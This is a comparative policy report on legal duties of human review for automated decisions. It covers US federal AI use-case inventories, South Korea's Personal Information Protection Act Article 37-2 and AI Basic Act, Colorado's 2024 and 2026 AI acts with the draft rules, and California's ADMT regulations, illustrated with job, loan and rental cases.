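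The Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact uses when FedScoop surveyed agencies in April. Its inspector general later called for better classification of such uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)), which makes the earlier answer less reassuring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the SBA had published no inventory until spring 2026. The SBA had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans, FedScoop reported. Before the 2025 memo, GAO had already recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete their inventories.

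If a field is false, the agency's chief AI officer can correct it and stop the system, but that officer must also promote AI within the agency. OMB checks submissions against its list of required fields, so it should catch a blank more easily than a false "yes". Inspectors general and the GAO can examine the underlying records and publish their findings, but can only recommend changes. Congress can hold hearings or withhold money.

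The person affected has the least power to act on a false entry in the inventory. Someone ICE detained after a wrong match can't sue under the memo, but the inventory might help as evidence in a case under another law. For example, it might show that ICE knew in January that its app had no appeal process.

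## South Korea's right to refuse and its duties for high-impact AI, 2024 to 2026

South Korea has two human review mandates, and both bind private companies. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024, lets people object to fully automated decisions. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires human oversight of AI in areas such as hiring and lending. A job applicant rejected by software can personally invoke Article 37-2, which nobody can do with the US memo. The AI Basic Act may do more to improve the software, but it lets the applicant demand much less.

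### What a company must do after each request

Article 37-2 covers decisions that a "completely automated system" makes by processing personal information, whether or not the system uses AI. Under the English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, a person can object to such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. They can ask for an explanation of any such decision, even if it doesn't significantly affect them.

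The decree that implements the act adds a third request, for a review. Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* (2024), an English translation, sets out the company's duties:

| Request | Decisions it covers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Those with a significant effect on rights or duties | Stop applying the decision or have a person process the case again, then report the result |
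| Explanation | All | Explain the result, the main personal information used, the main criteria and the procedure; general information is enough if the effect is not significant |
| Review | All | Consider the person's comments or extra information, then report whether they made a difference |

The Korean decree is clearer than China's similar right, which leaves open what happens after a refusal. Under the decree, a company can either withdraw the automated rejection or have a person handle the case. But if the company only withdraws the rejection, the decree does not specify who or what must then decide the application.

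A review might not involve a person, because the company has to consider whether it can reflect the comments "in an automated decision", which it could do by running the software again with the new information. The decree also sets no standard, such as training or a minimum time, for the person who reprocesses a case after a refusal.

The company has 30 days to respond and can extend the deadline twice, by up to 30 days each time, if it has a justifiable reason. A job applicant could wait 90 days, by which time the job may be filled. The company can also reject a person's refusal of an automated decision, or a request for review, for a "compelling reason", which the decree does not define.

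Companies must publish that they make automated decisions, the main information they use and how to object. Objecting must be no harder than it was for people to give the company their information, so a company that takes applications online should not require objections by post. A notice on the company's website is normally enough, so a rejected applicant may have to look for it.

### When people lose the right to refuse

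Article 37-2 excludes automatic dispositions by administrative authorities, which are official decisions made by a fully automated system under the general law on public administration. This exclusion is the broadest because it removes the rights to an explanation and a review as well as the right to refuse. Asia Business Daily's *3% Fine on Sales for Personal Data Breach* described the new rights in 2023 as covering job interviews and the selection of welfare recipients, but the article would not cover a welfare decision made by automatic disposition.

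People also lose the right to refuse if the decision rests on their consent, a statute or a contract. According to *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 개정안 국무회의 의결* (2024), a note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, this applies only if the company made the automation clear beforehand, for example in a consent form or contract, or a statute clearly provides for it. The person can still ask for an explanation or a review.

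Requiring clear wording is useful because a vague form should not remove the right to refuse. But a company can still remove the right by adding a clear sentence to a form that applicants have little choice but to accept. In a 2022 government survey, 62.2% of the public said they did not read privacy notices in detail. People who accept such a form may get only a second automated result, whereas people who consent under the GDPR are still entitled to human intervention on request.

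### A job applicant rejected by software

A company in Busan might ask applicants to record a video interview, use software to score the recordings and reject everyone below a cut-off, and have managers meet those who passed. In a 2023 study by the Human Resources Development Service of Korea, 62% of companies with at least 1,000 employees used AI in recruitment, and 20% relied on AI alone to screen documents.

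A rejected applicant first has to show that the system was completely automated. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the privacy regulator, judges this by looking at the individual rejection. Its 2024 guidance treats a rejection after only an AI interview as fully automated, even if managers take part in later stages. Under the guidance, the PIPC also considers whether human involvement was "substantial and meaningful", so a clerk's click on "confirm" for the list of rejections should not count as human involvement.

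This is a sensible way to treat the applicant, for whom the process ended with the software. Ius Laboris, a network of employment law firms, also describes an automated decision as a final decision that affects someone's rights or obligations. But legal scholars who compared Article 37-2 with the GDPR in 2024 doubted that the article's text supports the commission's reading. The GDPR covers a *decision* based solely on automated processing, while Article 37-2 refers to a completely automated *system*, so the company could argue that its recruitment system includes the managers and is not completely automated. An official commentary on the administrative law that first used the phrase excludes partly automated systems, and a Korean court might not follow the commission's guidance.

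The effect of the rejection is also open to dispute. The commission considers:

- whether the decision concerns life, physical safety or fundamental rights;
- whether the person loses a right or can no longer exercise it;
- whether it imposes a duty that is hard to accept;
- whether the restrictions continue;
- whether the person can avoid or reverse the effect.

Losing a chance at a job is serious, but nobody has a right to be hired, so a company might argue that a rejection has only a practical effect, not a legal one. The GDPR avoids this problem by also covering effects that are "similarly significant" to legal ones.

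Even an applicant who wins both arguments has no right to refuse if the application form clearly stated that software would decide who passed the interview stage and the applicant agreed. The applicant can still ask for the main criteria and point out, for example, that a bad connection cut off an answer. The company must consider this and report whether it made a difference, but a manager does not have to watch the recording.

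### A refused car loan

The car loan applicant has to use a different law. Baker McKenzie notes that Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act takes precedence when a company evaluates someone's credit entirely by computer.

According to *자동화평가 결과에 대한 설명요구서*, a request form from the card company BC Card, customers can ask whether an evaluation was automated and get an explanation of the result, the main criteria and the underlying information. They can then submit information in their favour, have mistakes corrected or deleted, and ask for a recalculation.

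Like a machine review in Brazil, a recalculation can correct a result based on a wrong entry, such as a repaid debt still listed as owed, but it does little for someone whose data are correct. The form does not list a right to refuse the automated evaluation or to have a person make the decision.

A lender can also reject a request if granting it would make the financial relationship difficult to set up or maintain, or if the customer has made three or more requests about the same transaction. The limit on repeat requests seems reasonable. The first ground is broad, since a lender could argue that it cannot offer instant loans if customers keep reopening their scores.

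Few people seem to use these rights. Credit bureaus received 36,224 requests for explanations between 2018 and mid-2022, according to the National Assembly Research Service. People looked up their credit scores more than 3.8 million times in the same period, or about 105 times for every request. Many of those people probably had no complaint about their score. But people know that credit scores exist and matter, and they would probably ask for explanations even less often about software they have never heard of.

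### A right to object or a general ban

The scholars who compared the two laws would prefer Korea to prohibit significant automated decisions in principle, which is how European regulators interpret the GDPR. Like China's right, Article 37-2 does not help people who do not know that software decided their case, and the individual probably has to prove that the right applies. The scholars think a ban would cost companies little because the article covers so few decisions.

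By that argument, a ban would also have limited effect. If Korea kept the exclusions for consent, statutes and contracts, most companies could continue as before by adding a sentence to their forms. Requiring human intervention even when someone has consented would probably help more people, and would still allow automated decisions for those who are content with them.

The commission's guidance covers nominal reviewers and multi-stage processes, but it cannot turn the right to refuse into a ban on automated decisions. The text clearly lets companies make such decisions until someone objects. By mid-2024, no court had given an authoritative interpretation.

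Korean law is stronger than the GDPR on explanations. Korea's Article 37-2 gives people an express right to an explanation, and the decree lists what it must contain, while Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations. The scholars object that for decisions without a significant effect, a company can just repeat the general information on its website. This saves companies from explaining every trivial use of AI, but someone who wants a review may not learn enough to know what to correct.

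### Which AI is high-impact

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act's duty of human oversight applies to *high-impact AI*, though the Act also regulates generative AI and very large models. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), high-impact systems are those likely to have a significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights, or to put them at risk.

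The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on companies' duties, lists ten areas:

- energy supply;
- drinking water;
- health care;
- medical devices;
- nuclear facilities;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests;
- hiring and loan screening;
- transport;
- government decisions on public services;
- the assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school.

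The government can add areas by decree, according to CSET's English translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

The list of high-impact uses covers both the job interview and the car loan. It also covers government decisions on public services, including some that Article 37-2 excludes. The definition does not mention full automation, so adding a clerk should not by itself stop a system from counting as high-impact. A company might still argue that its software has no significant impact if a loan officer really reconsiders every case.

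A company first assesses for itself whether its AI system is high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the science ministry to confirm, though the guideline states that this is optional. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reported that the draft decree provided for a 30-day verification process. A company that does not ask can rely on its own assessment until the ministry investigates.

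### What human oversight means in practice

For high-impact AI, Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires a risk management plan, a way of explaining results, measures to protect users, and human management and supervision. Companies must document all this and keep the records for five years. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that companies must make efforts to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, which is weaker than a duty to complete an assessment.

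A ministry notice, quoted in the guideline, describes the duty of supervision in more detail. During development, the company should define when a person can intervene and provide a way to do so immediately, such as an emergency stop. Once the system is running, it should check regularly for errors and declining performance, and train people to understand what the system can and cannot do.

These measures amount to a general duty of oversight. They address training and authority, two of the criteria for adequate review, but do not require anyone to read a rejected applicant's file. The guideline describes arrangements in which a person makes the decision, monitors the software's decisions, or takes no part in them. The company can choose the level of involvement that suits the risk. It does not need round-the-clock monitoring, and existing staff can oversee the system if they have clear authority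 to intervene.

The guideline comes closer to individual review where it discusses complaints. If a user objects to a decision, the company providing the service needs a procedure for responding, for example by having a human expert re-examine the decision or by explaining the reasons from the system's logs, so an explanation alone might be enough. The guideline is not legally binding, and the act lets the minister only recommend compliance with the more detailed notice. A company that ignored both could still breach Article 34, but the ministry would have to show that the company's supervision was inadequate under the act's much more general wording.

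Companies must publish, at their premises or on their website, the name and contact details of the person who supervises each high-impact system, a requirement that is easy to check. A rejected applicant could write to that person, though the act does not require them to reconsider the rejection.

### Who counts as an operator

The duties apply to *operators*, which are either developers that make and supply AI or companies that use a developer's AI to provide their own AI products or services. A *user* receives such a product or service and has no duties under the act, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) points out. The act defines an *affected person* as someone whose life, safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects.

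The Busan company might be only a user. In the guideline's example of an AI interview tool from the Korean firm Genesis Lab, the users include job applicants and the HR managers of the firm's corporate clients. If the same applies in Busan, the tool's supplier must provide human oversight, but the employer that uses it to reject people has no such duty. Article 37-2 does cover the employer, because the employer processes the applicants' personal information. The two laws would then apply to different companies for the same interview, and the employer would have to answer an applicant's objection even though the supplier is the company that knows how the software works.

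The same problem arises with loans, though less clearly. According to Shin & Kim, a business that develops its own AI and provides loan screening services has duties as both a developer and a service provider. A bank that buys scoring software and uses it only on its own customers is harder to classify, because it receives an AI product like any other user but also uses it to provide a service to the public.

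A company that counts as an operator cannot leave human oversight entirely to the system's developer. The decree lets a service provider that has not substantially changed the system rely on the developer's work on risk management, explanations and user protection, but it does not list human supervision. This makes sense because a developer that builds a stop button cannot make sure that a bank using the system has someone ready to press it.

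Operators must also tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI. A job applicant who talks to interview software may count as a user and get this notice, but a loan applicant whose file is scored by software in the background might be only an affected person and so not get it. Operators need not give notice if the use of AI is obvious or if they use it purely for internal business. Some employers may try to invoke the internal-business exception.

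### A small fine and a long grace period

The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is KRW 30 million, roughly US$20,000. An operator can be fined for failing to give users advance notice. An operator with inadequate human oversight first receives a corrective order, and risks a fine if it disobeys. The fine is too small to deter a large bank, but an order to change its system could cost the bank much more.

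The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will not normally impose fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. A help desk advises companies in the meantime.

Companies had a good reason to ask for more time. The ministry published its formal draft of the decree on 12 November 2025 and took comments until 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The act took effect a month after comments closed. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that a government agency published practical guidelines for operators the day the act took effect.

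### Too narrow or too broad

Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, described a dispute over the draft decree between critics who considered AI "effectively unregulated" under it and others who feared for the country's competitiveness. Civil society groups objected that the decree's scope was too limited and that it neglected risks to human rights.

Technology companies thought the rules went too far. CCIA (2025), a trade association whose members include large American technology firms, had serious concerns about how the government would identify high-impact systems and wanted more precise definitions. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that the act's definitions cover ordinary tools and that the act makes companies file reports when it should measure how well their systems perform.

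The ministry answered the critics in general terms, saying the draft reflected the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries. It offered industry more, adopting a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and planning a period of guidance before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

Both complaints have some basis. The supplier of an interview tool must write plans, publish summaries and keep records for five years, but none of this shows that anyone supervises the tool well. The employer that uses the tool may have no duty under the act, and a rejected applicant has no clear right to a human decision. More precise definitions would help suppliers, but applicants would be better off only if the duties also applied to employers that use AI to make decisions about people.

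### No known penalty under Article 37-2

As far as is known, the privacy commission has not publicly penalised any company for breaching Article 37-2. Its prominent cases concern data security. It imposed a penalty of KRW 12.836 billion on GS Retail, one of several companies that had failed to protect personal information adequately (PIPC). PIPC's *What's New* lists a record fine for the online retailer Coupang over data breaches of KRW 624.681 billion, more than 20,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

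The commission can therefore impose large penalties, but both it and parliament have other priorities. An amendment to the privacy act took effect on 11 September 2026, and its main changes concern executives' responsibilities, security certification, data leak notices and higher penalties for serious or repeated breaches, according to Shin & Kim's *개정 「개인정보 보호법」 시행 및 추가 개정안 관련 동향* (2026).

The lack of known penalties does not show that companies comply. The commission may never learn that a company ignored one applicant's objection, whereas a leak can expose millions of people at once and is hard to hide. The consent exclusion also leaves many applicants who object without a right to refuse, so a company can reject their objections without breaking any rule.

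The science ministry's record on human oversight is even harder to judge, because the AI Basic Act has been in force for less than a year. Under the grace period, routine investigations and fines will not begin before 22 January 2027.

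## Colorado's law of 2024 and its replacement in 2026

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in decisions about individuals, Senate Bill 24-205. It never took effect. The legislature postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with the narrower Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Unlike the federal memoranda, both acts bind private companies, and both let someone refused a job or an apartment ask for a human reviewer. The 2026 act defines the review much more carefully, but a company can decline a review that would not be commercially reasonable.

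### The duty of care in the 2024 act

The 2024 act covered *high-risk* AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. A decision was consequential if it had a material effect on whether, or on what terms, someone got education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output assisted in making the decision and could alter the result, even if an employee then confirmed it.

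The act mainly required a system's developers and its *deployers* (the companies that use it to make decisions) to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*. This included unlawful differences in how a system affected people of different races, ages or sexes. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes the act as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose such a duty. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system every year.

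Human review was a smaller part of the act. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's interest, for example because a delay might endanger their life. Few companies could have claimed that human review was technically infeasible, since an employee can nearly always reread an application. But the act set no standard for the reviewer, so a company could have assigned an untrained clerk and allowed two minutes for each file.

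Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in 2025, which also included an appeal with human review. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March.

### Why the act never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, but wrote to legislators that he worried a complicated set of rules in one state would hold back new technology. He also objected that the act covered discriminatory results whether or not anyone intended them, and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. An attempt to revise it failed in spring 2025, and that August the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

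Technology companies warned that the act would drive business out of the state. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's note, describes several years of negotiation between advocates of stronger consumer protection and people worried about the costs for companies with customers or staff in Colorado. A policy work group then proposed a replacement. According to Mondaq, the proposal already included a notice after an adverse outcome and a way to request human review.

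The companies reasonably complained about the cost of compliance, especially for an employer that buys a hiring tool and can't see how it works. But the duty of care addressed patterns of discrimination that are hard to detect by reviewing individual decisions. If software scores older applicants slightly lower, each applicant sees only one rejection, and a reviewer who looks at one file may find nothing wrong with it. An annual assessment of the whole system is more likely to reveal the pattern.

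The federal government was also pressing states over their AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump criticised Colorado's act in an executive order as an example of excessive state regulation. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* explains that the order required the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order also gave the Secretary of Commerce until 11 March 2026 to identify state laws that the administration considered burdensome. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah legislators that their AI transparency bill was "unfixable", the first known case of the White House directly pressing state legislators on AI policy.

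An executive order can't void a state law; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. But in April 2026, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued over the Colorado act. The legislature passed the replacement within weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) includes the lawsuit in its history of the replacement, along with two years of delays and failed amendments. The order and the lawsuit probably made it harder to leave the old act in place, but Polis had asked for changes long before either.

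### What the 2026 act covers

The replacement dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, but kept the duties toward individuals. The Trump administration did roughly the reverse when it revised the federal memorandum in 2025.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" a consequential decision. The definition has two parts, and both must be true:

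- the output is more than a minimal factor in the decision;
- the output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by limiting the options.

The act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. It also excludes tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a person to review, if they don't produce a score or recommendation that influences the result. The act's scope is narrower than that of Canada's directive, which can cover a summary of an applicant's file. But it is much broader than it would be under a test of full automation, such as the one in California's regulations, which start on the same day as the act.

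The 2026 law covers decisions about education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services, but no longer legal services. A higher price or worse terms can also count as a covered decision if they are likely to limit someone's access. A landlord who demands a very large deposit because of an applicant's score may therefore have to comply even if they accept the applicant.

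The act has no general exemption for small companies. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that it applies whatever the organisation's size and includes nonprofits. But it has large exemptions for particular sectors and uses:

- Insurers that are subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as compliant, except when they act as employers.
- Health care providers in Colorado and other bodies covered by federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, again except as employers. If they use ADMT to decide who gets financial help with medical bills, they must explain how to request a human review where one applies.
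- Schools and colleges under the federal law on student records can use their existing complaint procedures.
- Fraud prevention, identity checks and controls on money laundering are outside the definition of a consequential decision.

Because of the fraud exemption, a customer may have no right to a review under this act if a bank's software closes their account on suspicion of fraud, even though a person could often correct a mistaken accusation by reading the customer's explanation.

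### The statutory definition of meaningful human review

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the decision. The act defines the review by what the reviewer can do, knows and looks at:

| Words of the act | What they require |
|---|---|
| "authority to approve, modify, or override" the decision | The reviewer can change the result without asking for permission |
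| "considers relevant, available primary evidence" | The reviewer looks at material such as payslips or court records, as well as the score |
| "is trained to conduct the review" | The deployer prepares the reviewer for this task |
| "does not default to the system output" | The reviewer doesn't treat the software's answer as correct unless someone disproves it |
| "access to sufficient information to understand" the output | The reviewer knows the output's intended use, limitations, kinds of input and main factors |

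This covers training, information and authority, three of the four criteria for adequate review. The ban on defaulting to the output also directly addresses the problem of the clerk who clicks "confirm", though it is the hardest element to check.

The criteria do not specify how much time a reviewer must have. A landlord could appoint a trained manager with full authority but give her 200 reviews to finish in a day. She could hardly consider the evidence properly at that speed, so the landlord would probably be in breach, but a regulator would have to infer the breach from her workload.

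The 2026 act requires a deployer to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 test was whether human review was possible, while the new one lets a company argue that review costs too much. The act doesn't define "commercially reasonable", so the requirement's effect depends heavily on the attorney general's rules.

### What the draft rules would add

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The department filed a first draft on 11 August 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a revised draft was due by 23 September. It came out on 6 October, 20 days before the public hearing.

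The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have made the review considerably more demanding than the act does. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone other than the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the company had to protect them from retaliation. ADMT could not assist with the review, though a tool that only organises the file might still be allowed, because the act doesn't count such tools as ADMT.

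The draft also required a company to acknowledge a request within 10 days and send a reasoned answer within 45. The company had to record who did the review, when, what evidence was available and why the reviewer upheld or changed the decision. The records had to include timestamps, which could help an investigator find reviewers who spent only seconds on each file.

Under the draft, a company would decide whether a review was commercially reasonable by weighing factors such as the harm to the person, whether that harm could be reversed, the company's size and the cost of one more review. The company would have to prove its case with specific evidence. If someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, a review would be presumed reasonable unless it was impossible or could not change the result.

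One example in the August draft is less protective. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card because her credit score is below the limit. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and confirms the refusal, without having to look at the underlying evidence. This may be sensible for a store card with a fixed limit, but it is hard to reconcile with the statutory duty to consider relevant primary evidence. If the customer's score was low because of a medical debt that she had since repaid, checking the software wouldn't reveal that.

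### The dispute over the October draft

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, to the October version. Crenshaw argues that the version's rule on human review still goes beyond the act, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override. But the statutory definition also requires the reviewer to consider evidence, understand the output and not default to it.

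Crenshaw's objection to the trigger is stronger. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two competing tests for material influence, and the October draft uses the second. As he describes the draft, software is presumed to have influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the result was consistent with it. The presumption would therefore cover a loan officer who studies the whole file and independently agrees with the score. Crenshaw thinks this confuses correlation with causation and gives companies less reason to pay for careful human decisions.

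The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. This division of the burden seems fair, because only the company has records of how its officer worked.

The draft also accepts consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal. That makes sense for a rule that a person wrote, such as a minimum income. Accepting a cut-off on the software's own score would be a serious gap, because a landlord who rejected everyone scoring below 60 could argue that the software had no material influence.

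Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups pressed the attorney general at the hearing on 26 October to revise the rules and allow more time to comply. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged stronger rules. The department had apparently not published a final version by early December 2026, so the August standards for reviewers remain a proposal, and the October draft may have changed some of them.

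### One rental application under both acts

A large property company in Denver uses software to score rental applicants from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone below 60. One applicant scores 48, mainly because a data broker has attached someone else's eviction to her file. A leasing agent sees the score and clicks "decline".

| Step | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decision covered? | Yes, the score is a substantial factor in a housing decision | Yes, the score materially influences a residential lease |
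| Before the decision | The company assesses the software for discrimination every year and tells applicants that it uses it | The company posts a notice, for example a link beside the application form |
| After the refusal | It gives the main reasons and explains how the software contributed | Within 30 days, it describes the decision, the software's role and the applicant's rights |
| Wrong data | She can correct the eviction record | She can correct the eviction record, but not the score itself |
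| Human review | An appeal to a person if technically feasible | Meaningful human review if commercially reasonable |
| Standard for the reviewer | None | The five elements of the definition |

The 2026 act requires a description of the decision but doesn't expressly require the main reasons for it. The August draft would restore the duty to give those reasons and would also require the company to disclose her score. Without these disclosures, she might not learn about the eviction until she asked for her data.

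Correcting the record may be enough to solve her problem, because she passes if her score rises to 71 once the eviction is removed. Under the August draft, *reconsideration* means repeating the decision with the right data and telling her the result, which the software could do without a person.

She needs a human reviewer if the record is accurate but misleading. Perhaps the eviction case was hers, but a court dismissed it because the previous landlord had lost her payments. The draft includes a similar case, in which a tenant's file lists lease violations but omits that an investigation cleared her. The reviewer must then consider the evidence the tenant sends.

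The company could object that the review isn't commercially reasonable. The August draft treats the loss of housing as the denial of a basic need, so the company would have to show that a review was impossible or could not change the result. Its best argument might be that she can rent elsewhere, so the harm isn't irreversible. The draft's examples, which concern a tenant about to lose her existing home, don't settle this point.

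Even if she wins, the decision could arrive too late. The company has 45 days under the August draft, and Denver landlords will not usually leave an apartment empty for that long. The draft provides for suspending an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but for a refusal that would mean holding the apartment for her. She might get only a fair chance at the next vacancy.

### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

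If the company ignores her request, she can't sue under either act. Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. She can still sue under other laws, for example for housing discrimination or over an inaccurate background report, and complying with the 2026 act does not give the company a defense in such a case.

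If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, the company first gets a notice and 60 days to do so. This could help the applicant, since the simplest correction is to give her the review. But a company could also wait for a notice before offering reviews. The attorney general can skip the notice if the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly.

The state expects enforcement to be modest at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act in the year to June 2027, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can also use its existing staff, and the act applies for only half of that year, but one additional part-time employee can't inspect many landlords, employers and banks.

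From January 2028 the attorney general must report every year how many cases the office has brought, how many chances to correct violations it has offered, and how many companies failed to use them. These figures would be better evidence than the self-reports that Canadian and US federal agencies publish. But the subsection that contains both the reporting duty and the 60-day correction period expires on 1 January 2030, so there will be only two annual reports unless the legislature extends it.

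### The lawsuit and the start date

The act does not make its start date depend on whether the attorney general finishes the rules in time, though Davis Polk describes it that way. If the rules are late, companies will have to comply with the statutory definition of human review without an official explanation of when a review is commercially reasonable.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in early October that enforcement was on hold after xAI sued over the earlier act. The repeal removed that act's duty of care, so xAI would probably need new arguments to challenge the replacement. No court is known to have ruled on whether the 2026 act is valid, and it is unclear whether the hold extends to it.

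The attorney general's office has continued to prepare for 1 January. According to Crenshaw, its letter with the October draft promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. He objects that the promise isn't binding and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules appear, or staged deadlines that begin with the most important duties, in which he includes human review. The promise is also of limited value because Attorney General Phil Weiser is term-limited and leaves office in January 2027, after which his successor will decide which cases to bring.

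## California's and New York City's definitions of human involvement, 2023 to 2026

California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply only if no qualified person takes part in the decision. A company can therefore avoid these rules by having a competent employee decide each case. Doing so is much harder under Colorado's test of material influence. New York City's law on hiring software has a limit similar to California's. The city has enforced that law since July 2023, and its record shows that outsiders have difficulty telling whether a company is covered.

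### Three conditions for human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT, a term that Colorado's act also uses, as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or "substantially replace", human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it by using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must:

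- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A clerk who clicks "confirm" on a list of rejections fails the second condition. A leasing agent who studies every file but needs a manager's permission to override the score fails the third. In both cases the software still counts as ADMT, so having a nominal reviewer doesn't exempt the company from the rules.

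The conditions cover knowledge, information and authority, but not time. Some commenters asked the agency to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time". It declined, replying in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published answers to comments, that analysing the output already includes spending the necessary time on it. This reply would help the agency in a case against an employer whose recruiters spend three seconds on each résumé, although a court might give more weight to the text of the rules. Businesses worried that a reviewer could never get through all the "relevant" information. The agency kept the word "relevant" but said that reviewers don't have to examine everything.

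The rules apply to *significant decisions*, which provide or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. They bind businesses but not government bodies or many nonprofits. Businesses that already use ADMT for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### Opting out or appealing to a person

Suppose a landlord in Sacramento lets software accept or reject tenants. Before collecting an applicant's information for this purpose, the landlord must explain what the software will decide, how it works and how to opt out. If an employee has a minor role that doesn't count as human involvement, the explanation must cover that role too.

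An applicant who opts out in time can stop the landlord from running the software on her application. Any other technology that makes the decision without human involvement would also be ADMT, so in practice a person who meets the three conditions has to make the decision.

The landlord doesn't have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and consider any supporting material the applicant sends. The appeal must be easy to make. Many landlords will probably prefer the appeal, because a person then has to review only the decisions that applicants appeal.

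The opt-out works best before the decision. If the applicant opts out later, the landlord has 15 business days to stop processing her information with the software, but the rules don't expressly require a new decision. An appeal is more useful to an applicant the software has already rejected, provided she remembers the earlier notice, because the landlord doesn't have to mention the software again when rejecting her.

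An employer can refuse job applicants both the opt-out and the appeal to a human reviewer if it uses the software only to assess how well they would do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that assigns work or sets pay. A rejected applicant can still ask how the software reached its result.

### How the definition narrowed

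The agency first invited comments in February 2023. Its formal draft, the *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning that a person uses the technology's output as a key factor. One example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. Under that wording, the rules would have covered such software even if the reviewer was careful and well trained.

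Business groups opposed the draft. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2025) argued that it conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. In February 2025, 18 state legislators sent a letter criticizing the draft on the legislature's letterhead. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reports that the lead signer later confirmed the Chamber had drafted the letter. Governor Gavin Newsom then wrote to the agency's board that the rules could "impose substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*.

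In May 2025 the board voted unanimously for a narrower draft, which changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace" and added the three conditions. The *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency wanted to focus on a riskier use of the technology, simplify the rules for businesses and bring them closer to other jurisdictions' laws. The agency left open the possibility of widening the definition later.

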